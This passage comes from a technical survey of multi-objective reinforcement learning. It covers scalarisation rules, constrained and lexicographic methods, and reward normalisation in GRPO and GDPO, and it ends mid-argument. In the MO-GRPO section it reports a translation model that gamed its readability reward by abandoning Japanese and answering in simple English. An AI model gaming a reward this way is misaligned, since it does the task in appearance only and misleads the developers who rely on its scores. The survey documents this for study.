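An algorithm can also fail because it averages too early. Many multi-objective methods learn the expected return vector of each action and apply the utility only when they choose. Vamplew and colleagues call the resulting error value function interference. They demonstrate it with three objectives and a utility of 2v₁ − v₂v₃, where the last two objectives are always negative. In the smallest test, the agent chooses once between two actions, here called X and Y:

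| Action | Possible returns | Expected utility of the return | Utility of the expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), equally likely | 9 | 5 |
| Y | (8, −3, −3) | 7 | 7 |

If individual episodes matter, X is better, because either outcome is worth 9. But the agent stores only X's average, (7, −3, −3). That average has a utility of 5, so the agent prefers Y. Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and exploration level. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent ended with the wrong action in all but one trial. Higher rates sometimes worked, because the estimate then follows the latest outcome instead of the average, but they are unlikely to suit larger random environments.

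The same error can arise in a deterministic environment. In a second test, X leads to a state where the agent chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and Y leads to a state where the best choice earns (8, −3, −3). X is now the better first move on either criterion. But the two choices after X are tied at a utility of 9, and Q-learning normally breaks ties at random, so the value it learns for X drifts towards the average of the two vectors and the agent again prefers Y. This would do no harm with a single reward or a linear utility, because the average of tied choices would then have the same utility as each of them.

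When the agent broke ties by always taking the lower-numbered action, 1,493 fewer trials ended with the wrong policy, almost 30% of all trials. Some settings still failed in most or all trials, and Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the preferred action was changing back and forth while the estimates settled. To test this, they lowered one reward of one tied action, and a reduction of 0.0001 was enough for almost every trial to end with the best policy.

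A difference of 0.0001, which no user would notice, changed the policy that training usually produced, even though X was the best first move before and after the change. The learning algorithm, not the optimal policy, was sensitive to the difference.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent can learn the whole distribution of return vectors for each action, then average the utility of those returns. Or it can receive a single reward at each step, based on the change in the utility of its accumulated return. Without discounting, this reward is u(**P**ₜ₊₁) − u(**P**ₜ), where **P**ₜ is the total collected by step t. The rewards sum to the utility of the final return minus a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel. Ordinary reinforcement learning then works if the state includes **P**ₜ. But with a single reward, the agent no longer learns separate values for the objectives,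 so it can't produce policies for several preferences at once or show which objective drove a decision.

### Solving a series of weighted sums

If the utility acts on average returns, algorithms can avoid the Bellman problem by solving weighted sums repeatedly and adjusting the weights between solutions. The max-min rule is the simplest case. With stochastic policies,

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i^\pi = \min_{w} \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi$$

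where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The right-hand side asks for the weights under which the best weighted score is lowest. In the three-action example, that is the kink at w = 0.5, where the best score is 5, the max-min value. Because the best score is a convex function of the weights, a downhill search can't get stuck at a false minimum. Such a search solves the problem for the current weights, moves weight from the objectives with high returns to those with low returns, and repeats.

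This search finds the right weights and value, but not necessarily the right policy. At w = 0.5, always choosing A maximises the weighted sum just as the even mix does, but leaves the worst objective at 0. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows this problem on Roijers and colleagues' version of the example and solves it by adding an entropy bonus of strength α. The best policy is then unique and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value under the current weights, including later entropy bonuses. For A, B and C at α = 0.5, the probabilities are about 47%, 47% and 6%. The worst objective then averages 4.9 instead of 5, and the gap closes as α approaches zero.

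The Tchebycheff rule needs one more element, since the ideal values are unknown at the start. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem as

$$\min_\pi \max_{w} \max_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m} \sum_i w_i \lambda_i\left(V_i^{\nu_i} + \iota - V_i^\pi\right)$$

The largest number in a list equals the largest weighted average of the list, which is why the maximum can become a search over weights w. Each νᵢ is a specialist policy that maximises objective i alone, and its value supplies the ideal. For fixed w and fixed specialists, the best π is the solution to an ordinary weighted-sum problem with weights wᵢλᵢ. Their algorithm, TchRL, repeats four steps:

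1. Multiply each wᵢ by an exponential function of that objective's estimated weighted shortfall, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Objectives that lag gain weight.
2. Update each specialist using its own reward.
3. Update the main policy using the weighted sum.
4. Run the main policy and the specialists to gather data, with a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried.

After T rounds, the output is a mixture of the T main policies. The agent picks one at random and follows it for the whole episode. The excess loss shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. A variant explores the environment once, before anyone has stated a preference, and then uses the stored data to compute a policy for any weights. With the smooth rule, an extra term keeps w from concentrating on one objective. The weights then converge faster, but the overall rate stays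 the same because exploration limits it.

The guarantee covers the mixture, not the last policy. Each round's main policy is deterministic, so in the three-action example the algorithm can approach the even mix only by producing A in some rounds and B in others. Someone who deployed only the final policy would get one extreme. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees for the last policy and an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies to future work. The proven method therefore applies where weighted sums already reach the whole front, so it offers control over which point on the front is reached but adds no new points.

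### Actor-critic methods

TchRL keeps a table entry for every state and action, which is impossible for large problems. Actor-critic methods train a critic to estimate values and use those estimates to adjust the policy, called the actor. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOCHA, an actor-critic algorithm that uses the Tchebycheff rule.

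The critic learns a separate value function for each objective. The actor uses these to compute one gradient per objective, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve that objective. The algorithm then solves a small optimisation problem to weight the gradients. One part of the problem is to find a direction that improves all the objectives together, and the other is to put more weight on objectives with large weighted shortfalls. The algorithm averages the weights over time before updating the policy.

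MOCHA's guarantee is weaker than TchRL's. When a policy depends on its parameters in a complicated way, finding even a weakly Pareto optimal one is NP-hard, so Hairi and colleagues aim for Pareto stationarity, which means that no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. Every Pareto optimal policy is stationary, but a stationary policy may not be Pareto optimal. A policy that picks C 99.9% of the time can nearly meet the condition because its gradients are close to zero, although the even mix is much better on both objectives.

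Reaching a stationarity error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor and an error from the critic's limited accuracy. The bound doesn't grow with the number of objectives, but it gets worse as the smallest Tchebycheff weight shrinks. To reach this rate, Hairi and colleagues let the gradient weights move by a fraction p²/t² at step t, where p is the smallest Tchebycheff weight. These fractions add up to so little that, with p = 0.2, at least 93% of the weighting stays at its starting value however long training lasts. The method with the best guarantee therefore behaves much like a fixed weighted sum. With a slower decay, the weights can change more in response to the shortfalls, but the bound is looser.

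MOCHA was tested on logs from the video app Kuaishou, with clicks, likes, comments, dislikes and watch time as objectives. Compared with a policy that imitated the logged recommendations, MOCHA raised clicks by 4.0%, likes by 8.0% and watch time by 7.0%, and cut dislikes by 42%, but comments fell by 4.1%. It had the best result on three of the five objectives, although it led on likes by only 1.329 to 1.328. None of the competing methods was a plain weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't test whether the nonlinear rule was responsible for these results.

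### Adapting the smoothing parameter

Direct comparisons with a weighted sum are less flattering to the Tchebycheff rule. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained a robot to search for objects while limiting its exposure and covering the area. They compared methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a result dominates, over eight sets of weights and five training runs each:

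| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Tchebycheff | 0.122 ± 0.060 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 ± 0.057 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.1 | 0.140 ± 0.079 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.5 | 0.165 ± 0.070 |
| Smooth, μ = 1 | 0.187 ± 0.061 |
| Smooth, μ = 5 | 0.192 ± 0.066 |
| Smooth, μ = 10 | 0.200 ± 0.050 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 ± 0.066 |
| PASTA (adaptive) | 0.291 ± 0.024 |

The weighted sum had a higher average than the original Tchebycheff rule and every smooth version up to μ = 5, and it matched the smooth version at μ = 10, which is nearly linear. The spreads overlap, so the individual rankings are uncertain, but the averages rise steadily as the rule becomes more linear. The original rule probably does worse because its gradient comes only from the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. The gradient changes abruptly when a different objective has the largest shortfall, and before the switch the network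 can lose features that the neglected objectives need.

PASTA, the new method, follows a schedule that steadily lowers μ during training, which makes the rule sharper. At each update, it also measures the share of objective pairs whose gradients point in opposing directions. If this share exceeds 40%, PASTA raises its target for μ from the scheduled value towards the maximum, in proportion to the excess. At 70%, the target is halfway between the two. A moving average prevents sudden changes in μ. When two gradients conflict, PASTA also removes the part of one that opposes the other, a technique called gradient projection. The critic has a separate output for each objective, and the smooth Tchebycheff rule determines how much each objective counts in the critic's training.

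PASTA scored well above every baseline, but the adaptive parameter doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Murillo-González and colleagues switched off the response to conflict and kept the rest, hypervolume was 0.295, slightly higher than the full method's. With μ fixed at 5 it was 0.290, although they note that this setting gave the worst result for some sets of weights. Removing gradient projection cut hypervolume to 0.187, below the plain weighted sum. As written in the paper, the policy update sums the projected gradients without Tchebycheff weights, so μ affects the policy only through the critic. They did not test a weighted sum with the same projection and critic. The closest case is μ fixed at 10, which is nearly linear. It scored 0.200 on its own and 0.262 with PASTA's other components, so these components account for about two thirds of the gap between the near-linear baseline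 and the full method.

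## The case for constraints, strict priorities and adaptive weights

To choose weights, a developer has to say how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Many people can't do this, but they can state a minimum ("at least 95% of answers in the right format") or an order ("safety first"). Constraints and priorities put these requirements directly into the training problem.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding safety to the weighted sum as one more reward doesn't guarantee a safe policy, because the result then depends on the weights. Suppose brevity has to average at least 3 in the running example, where the essay A earns (10, 0) for correctness and brevity, the one-word guess B earns (0, 10) and the middling answer C earns (4, 4). The policy switches from A to B at equal weights, so average brevity jumps from 0 to 10,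 and no weight reliably gives a value in between.

### The constrained problem

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the value of one reward, r₀, while the value of each other reward rᵢ has to reach a threshold bᵢ:

$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi \ge b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

The standard approach gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, a penalty rate for falling short, and combines everything in the Lagrangian:

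$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_0^\pi + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(V_i^\pi - b_i)$$

The thresholds don't depend on the policy. For fixed multipliers, the best policy is therefore the one that maximises the ordinary return from the effective reward r₀ + Σλᵢrᵢ. This is a weighted sum, except that the algorithm finds the weights. After each change to the policy, it updates every multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(V_i^\pi - b_i)\right)$$

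A constraint's multiplier increases while the policy violates the constraint and decreases, but never below zero, while the policy exceeds the threshold. Methods that alternate between updating the policy and updating the multipliers are called primal-dual.

In the example, the problem is to maximise correctness while brevity averages at least 3. The best policy chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, which gives (7, 3). Mixing A with C instead would require choosing C 75% of the time and would lower correctness to 5.5. With a multiplier λ on brevity, the effective rewards are 10 for A, 10λ for B and 4 + 4λ for C. The agent should always choose A if λ is below 1 and always choose B if λ is above 1. The correct multiplier is 1, because a mix of A and B can be optimal only when they tie.

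The correct multiplier is also 1 for every other threshold between 0 and 10, but the best mix changes with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4, for example, changes the mix from 70/30 to 60/40. The developer can therefore use the threshold to smoothly adjust a compromise that no change to the weight could reach. The multiplier measures how much correctness is lost for each extra point of brevity, which here is one point.

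Constraints can also fail. If the developer requires an average brevity of 11, which no policy can achieve, the multiplier rises without limit, and correctness eventually has almost no effect on the policy. If the policy must be deterministic, C is the best one that meets the original threshold of 3, but no multiplier selects it.

### Why the multiplier and the policy oscillate

Suppose that λ starts at 0, that η is 0.1, and that the agent always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. It chooses A, brevity falls short of the threshold by 3, and λ rises by 0.3. After four rounds λ is 1.2, so the agent switches to B. Brevity now exceeds the threshold by 7, λ drops to 0.5, and the agent goes back to A. The policy alternates indefinitely between writing only essays and writing only guesses. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1, but the policy still switches completely each time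 λ crosses 1. Training is unstable here because the policy is unstable at the tie.

Averaging the policies over all rounds fixes this. Each round of A raises λ by 0.3 and each round of B lowers it by 0.7, so λ can stay near 1 only if A occurs in 70% of rounds. The average of the policies is therefore the solution, even though neither policy is correct on its own. This is why classical guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, as TchRL's guarantee does.

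*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out two practical drawbacks of mixtures. A mixture requires storing every policy from training, and it satisfies the constraint only on average, so any one policy drawn from it may violate the constraint badly. In the example, 70% of draws produce a policy with no brevity. Practitioners therefore usually deploy the final policy, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

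### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) drew an early remedy from control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They observed that the usual multiplier update behaves like integral control, which responds to the accumulated total of past errors and so tends to react late and overshoot. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the violation is changing. If brevity is too low but rising quickly, the derivative term eases the pressure before the policy overshoots. They reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning.

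However, *Saute RL* (2022) later found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. On the Car Goal task, both had an average task score of 2.91. The average safety cost was somewhat lower with the extra terms (13.7 against 16.7), but the 99th-percentile cost was higher (83 against 64).

Recent work has concentrated on last-iterate convergence, which means a guarantee for the final policy instead of the mixture. The augmented Lagrangian method that Lu and colleagues use adds a quadratic penalty. With one constraint, and leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the agent maximises

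$$V_0^\pi - \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\max\left(0,\ b + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} - V_1^\pi\right)\right]^2$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The weight on the constrained reward is then effectively λ + β(b − V₁), or zero if that is negative. It includes a proportional response to the current violation, much as the control-based method does.

The curved penalty breaks the tie. In the example with β = 1 and λ = 0, the best policy chooses A 80% of the time, because at that point the effective weight on brevity is exactly 1. Choosing A more often would raise the weight and favour B, while choosing it less often would lower the weight and favour A. The method then raises λ by half the shortfall, to 0.5, and the share of A falls to 75%. Further updates reduce it to 72.5% and then closer to 70%. But a very large β makes the optimisation badly conditioned. On the continuous-control tasks of Safety-Gymnasium,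 Lu and colleagues report performance comparable to that of strong existing methods, including a Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization. These results support the method as a workable option with better theory, but they don't show a clear practical improvement.

In a second paper, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the same group (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the tie with an entropy bonus. The paper starts from dual descent, which solves the problem with the bonus for the current multiplier, λ, before changing λ. As in the max-min method, the bonus makes the best policy unique, and the policy then varies smoothly with λ. With a bonus of strength 0.5 and λ at about 0.957, the policy chooses A 69.5% of the time, B 29.6% and C 0.9%. Brevity averages 3, as required, but correctness drops slightly, from 7 to 6.98.

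Solving the inner problem accurately every time is slow, so the paper also analyses a version that makes K policy updates for each multiplier update. To reduce the error to ε, this version needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2ᴷ) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. When K is 1, the exponent is 3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The corresponding bound for the augmented Lagrangian method has an exponent of 6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. Unlike many earlier results, the new bound doesn't require every state to be a possible starting state. In a test with two actions, a standard primal-dual method oscillated while the new one converged. The proofs cover small tabular problems and simple log-linear policies, so they don't establish convergence for a large neural network.

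Li and colleagues keep the averaging but deploy a single policy, which they build by averaging how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. Values are linear in these frequencies, so the new policy's values are the average of the original policies' values. Averaging the action probabilities directly generally wouldn't preserve that average, because values are not linear in those probabilities. The resulting policy satisfies the constraints, and after T episodes its shortfall under a smooth Tchebycheff rule is on the order of 1/√T.

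Their algorithm also keeps every policy it runs during training within the limits, with high probability. To do so, it has to start from a known policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, such as a cautious rule-based driving controller. If no such policy is known, the algorithm first has to find one, and it commits some violations while searching.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) keeps the oscillation and uses it. The paper gives an example in which no linear combination of the rewards can induce the optimal policy, and solves it by adding the multipliers to the state. The agent learns what to do for each value of λ, and λ keeps changing after deployment. In the running example, such an agent would choose A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above. It would still alternate, but in the long run it would choose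 A 70% of the time, without storing old policies.

All these guarantees apply only to averages. A developer who needs every answer to score at least 3 on brevity has to set the limit for each response, and then C is the best choice.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies constraints to language models. Its algorithm, MOPO, maximises a primary objective while keeping secondary ones above adjustable thresholds. Agnihotri notes that Lagrangian methods often satisfy constraints poorly or oscillate, and MOPO instead uses closed-form updates. The developer must still choose the thresholds, but a threshold for harmlessness may be easier to discuss than a rate at which harmlessness trades against helpfulness.

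### Strict priorities

A lexicographic rule ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If correctness comes first in the example, A wins and brevity never matters. An action worth (9.99, 9) would still lose to A, even though few people would care about a difference of 0.01 in correctness. Estimated values are almost never exactly equal, so under a strict rule the lower priorities would rarely have any effect.

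Practical versions therefore keep every option within a tolerance ε of the best score on the first objective, then choose the one that scores highest on the second. With a tolerance of 0.05, the action worth (9.99, 9) beats A. The tolerance works like a constraint whose threshold moves with the best available score, and the choice can change abruptly when an option crosses that threshold.

Jia and How (2026) explain in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* why a large weight can't always replace a strict priority order. If the first objective changes in steps of 1 and the second has a range of 10, any weight above 10 on the first preserves the priority. If a longer task stretches the second objective's range to 100, the weight must exceed 100. In their delivery example, avoiding curbs that the robot can't climb takes priority over keeping off lawns, and a long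 route can accumulate a far larger lawn penalty than a short one.

Their method doesn't train a policy. It adjusts the paths that a fixed, pretrained policy proposes. Let f be the cost of violating the preference (driving on the lawn) and g the cost of an infeasible path (hitting a curb). The method moves the path against the direction ∇f + λ∇g, with

$$\lambda = \max\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2},\ 0\right)$$

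where φ is the rate at which g has to fall. This is the smallest λ that achieves the required rate. If reducing f already reduces g fast enough, λ is zero. If both gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and φ is 0.1, λ is 1.1. The path then moves slightly towards feasibility and makes no progress on the preference. Finally, the robot chooses among 16 candidate paths by a lexicographic rule with tolerances.

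In three runs over 60 delivery routes, the robot reached its goal on an average of 56.0 routes per run, compared with 49.7 to 51.0 with three tuned weighted sums. It drove 2.6 metres per route on lawns, compared with 6.3 to 6.8 with the weighted sums, but its routes were about 9 metres longer.

A second experiment measured how much tuning each method needs. A robot arm had to pass through a field of obstacles by a requested route. Jia and How varied the barrier constant, which controls φ, and the weight on feasibility in a weighted sum over the same numerical range. The percentages of successful runs were:

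| Parameter value | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rule | 75 | 77.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted sum | 35 | 45 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The weighted sum and the priority rule can both succeed every time, but the weighted sum does so only at a weight of 1. The best weight also depended on the size of each adjustment to the path. When Jia and How made the adjustments four times larger, the success rate at a weight of 1 fell from 100% to 56%, while it was 73% at a weight of 0.1 and 75% with the priority rule. They attribute the difference to what the parameter controls. A larger fixed weight pushes the arm harder and can push it away from the gaps it needs to use. The barrier sets a rate of decrease, so raising its constant has no further effect once the constant is large enough.

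The two parameters measure different things, so equal values aren't strictly comparable, and Jia and How claim no significant advantage in average success on this task. The result is good evidence that a priority can be easier to tune than a weight, but weaker evidence about policy stability, because the underlying policy never changed.

### Gated rewards

Language model developers often express a priority by gating one reward on another. An easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a threshold t:

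$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the mathematics model, a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. Suppose that on a hard problem a long answer is right 60% of the time and a short one 20%, with 1 point for correctness. The average rewards are then:

| Length reward | Long answer | Short answer |
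|---|---|---|
| Plain, weight 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Plain, weight 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Plain, weight 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Gated, weight 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the plain reward, the model does best by giving short, mostly wrong answers until the brevity weight falls below 0.4, so cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change its best strategy. With gating, a short answer earns the brevity reward only when it is right, so the long answer has a higher expected reward even at full weight.

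An experiment by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, shows a similar pattern. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model for reasoning, on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, which gives correctness a larger relative weight. They used both GRPO and their own variant, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The table gives accuracy and the share of answers over the limit, first on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, and then averaged over five benchmarks:

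| Training | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Mean accuracy | Mean over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, plain | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO, gated | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO, plain | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
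| GDPO, plain | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| GDPO, gated | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO, gated | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Lowering the weight on the plain length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers ran over the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights alone don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than the other, and that gating works better.

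The results support this for GDPO, where gating at full weight raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, but the evidence is much weaker for GRPO. With GRPO, gating at full weight gave the same AIME accuracy as lowering the plain weight to 0.25, but left six times as many answers over the limit. On the five-benchmark average, the lower plain weight was better on both measures. Gating also raised the number of overlong answers in every comparison at equal weights, so part of its accuracy gain may come from letting the model write more. Plain weights below 0.25 might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include them.

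Liu and colleagues also report that changing a weight has more predictable effects with gating. For GRPO, the share of overlong AIME answers rose steadily from 29% to 38%, 44% and 51% as the length weight fell from 1 to 0.25. For GDPO, it jumped from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then barely moved. So even with gating, a moderate change in a weight can have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

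### Weights that adapt during training

A Lagrange multiplier changes in response to a violated constraint. Other methods adjust the weights without any constraint, often using statistics of the rewards. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sets each weight to 1/σ, where σ is the reward's standard deviation in a sample of about 5% of the training set. This puts rewards with different units on a common scale. The paper then doubles the weight of the reward for covering the right topics and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

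*SAW* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The motive is that a language model learns some objectives sooner than others, and that noise from a nearly mastered reward then interferes with learning the rest. The two statistics can point in opposite directions. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, they are:

| Success rate p | 1/σ | Coefficient of variation |
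|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 0.10 |

When 99% of answers have the right format, weighting by 1/σ makes the rare failures count heavily, while weighting by the coefficient of variation nearly removes format from the update. The SAW paper reports consistent improvements with both GRPO and GDPO on two families of tasks. One weakness of the coefficient of variation is that adding a constant to every score changes it, and so changes the weights, even though the best policy for fixed weights stays the same.

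*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a third rule, which adjusts the weights according to the model's progress on each objective. It reports Pareto fronts that dominate those from fixed weights.

Some methods react to conflict between gradients instead. Jia and How's λ, for example, grows as the preference gradient opposes the feasibility gradient. PASTA, the robot-search method from the previous section, changes its smoothing parameter when too many pairs of objectives conflict. Ambadkar and colleagues, who keep the user's weights fixed, argue that explicitly editing the gradients breaks the limit that Proximal Policy Optimization places on each policy update.

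When the weights depend on the policy's own results, each update follows a different weighted sum, and the final policy may not maximise the one that the developer wrote down. Suppose the agent in the running example mixes A and B, and at every update the algorithm multiplies each reward by its current coefficient of variation. If A has a probability of 80%, the coefficient is 0.5 for correctness and 2 for brevity, so B scores 20 against A's 5, and the policy moves towards B. With equal base weights, the two actions score equally only when each has a probability of 50%. With base weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they score equally when A has a probability of 70%, whereas the policy would choose A every time if those weights were fixed.

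This adaptive rule is written as a weighted sum but behaves like a nonlinear combination that favours balance. It drives the policy to the point where A and B tie, so it can oscillate there as a Lagrange multiplier does. With a multiplier, however, the developer has stated a fixed problem and can check whether the final policy satisfies the constraints. An adaptive rule based on reward statistics usually has no such target, so the developer has to judge the compromise from the trained model's behaviour.

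## The case for normalising each reward before combining

How strongly a reward affects the policy depends on both its weight and how much it varies between responses. If the answers to one problem vary in length with a standard deviation of 200 words, the earlier length penalty of 0.01 points per word has a standard deviation of 2 points. A correctness reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so training will mainly shorten the answers.

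The 1/σ weights described earlier correct for this with one estimate of each reward's spread. Advocates of separate normalisation instead rescale every reward within each group of responses to the same prompt, then add the results. They argue that the stated weights control each reward's influence only if the rewards are on a common scale when added.

### Spread as a hidden weight

Let σ be the standard deviation of the weighted totals in a GRPO group and σᵢ the standard deviation of reward i alone. Let zᵢⱼ be the number of standard deviations by which response j beats the group's average on that reward. The advantage of response j is then

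$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sigma}\, z_{ij}$$

GRPO divides every term in the weighted sum by the same σ, the standard deviation of the total reward within a group. This standardises the size of the total but leaves the proportions between terms unchanged, so reward i contributes in proportion to wᵢσᵢ, its weight times its own standard deviation, not wᵢ alone.

The spread also depends on how difficult the reward is to earn. A reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A reward therefore has less influence on prompts where the model almost always or almost never earns it.

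*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which gives both a correlation of 0.71. Rewards that overlap still have more influence. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is unrelated, the paper's formula gives correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45.

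One experiment compared GRPO with MO-GRPO by training small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and answered in simple English, which scored highly on readability. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the original model's 69% of the time, and the GRPO translations 36% of the time. The two rewards don't fully explain the judge's preferences, since MO-GRPO won 89% of comparisons for a Qwen model even though both scores barely changed.

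A simpler test had 50 actions and three rewards. Each reward measured roughly the same underlying value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 or 0.1. MO-GRPO found good actions faster than GRPO, which learned little from the two less noisy rewards. This test favours normalisation because nearly all the spread in the most variable reward was noise. If that spread had reflected real differences between actions, dividing by it would have discarded useful information.

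The three-action example shows the same ambiguity. Suppose a group contains only A, which earns (10, 0), and B, which now earns (0, 2) instead of (0, 10). A plain sum favours A by 10 to 2. Separate normalisation with equal weights makes them tie, because A leads on correctness by as many standard deviations as B leads on brevity. The tie is right if the brevity scores are small only because of their units, but not if B is only slightly briefer than A.

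Attempts to make preferences independent of reward units predate GRPO. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki et al., 2020) introduced an algorithm that doesn't use reward weights. For each objective, the algorithm computes an improved distribution over actions, subject to a limit on how far it may move from the current policy. It then trains one policy to fit all these distributions. The developer expresses preferences through the limits, and an objective with a looser limit has more influence. Multiplying a reward by ten changes nothing, because the limit still allows the same movement.

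### How GDPO works

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in January 2026, applies separate normalisation to GRPO and adds a step across the whole batch. Their motivating example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The table shows the responses' total rewards and their advantages:

| Totals | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
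| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

These figures use a standard deviation that divides by n − 1. Dividing by n, as the other examples do, would give 1 instead of 0.71. With two responses, GRPO's advantages depend only on which response has the higher total. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that wins on both rewards should produce a stronger update than one that wins on only one.

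The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt and score each response on every reward.
2. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Multiply each normalised score by its weight and add the results.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

The normalised scores in each group add up to zero, so the batch mean is already zero. The last step therefore only rescales the advantages, which would otherwise grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues report that some runs without this step failed to converge.

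In the earlier example of a hard and an easy prompt, GRPO gave advantages of ±1 on both, although brevity had a tenth of the weight of correctness. GDPO handles this much better. Before the batch step, it gives ±1 on the hard prompt, where only correctness varied, and ±0.1 on the easy one, where only brevity varied. This works only if the 0.1 multiplies the normalised score. If the developer writes it into the reward itself, step 2 cancels it and brevity counts as much as correctness.

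### Which distinctions GDPO recovers

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish between responses with equal totals. In their example, three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's would not be.

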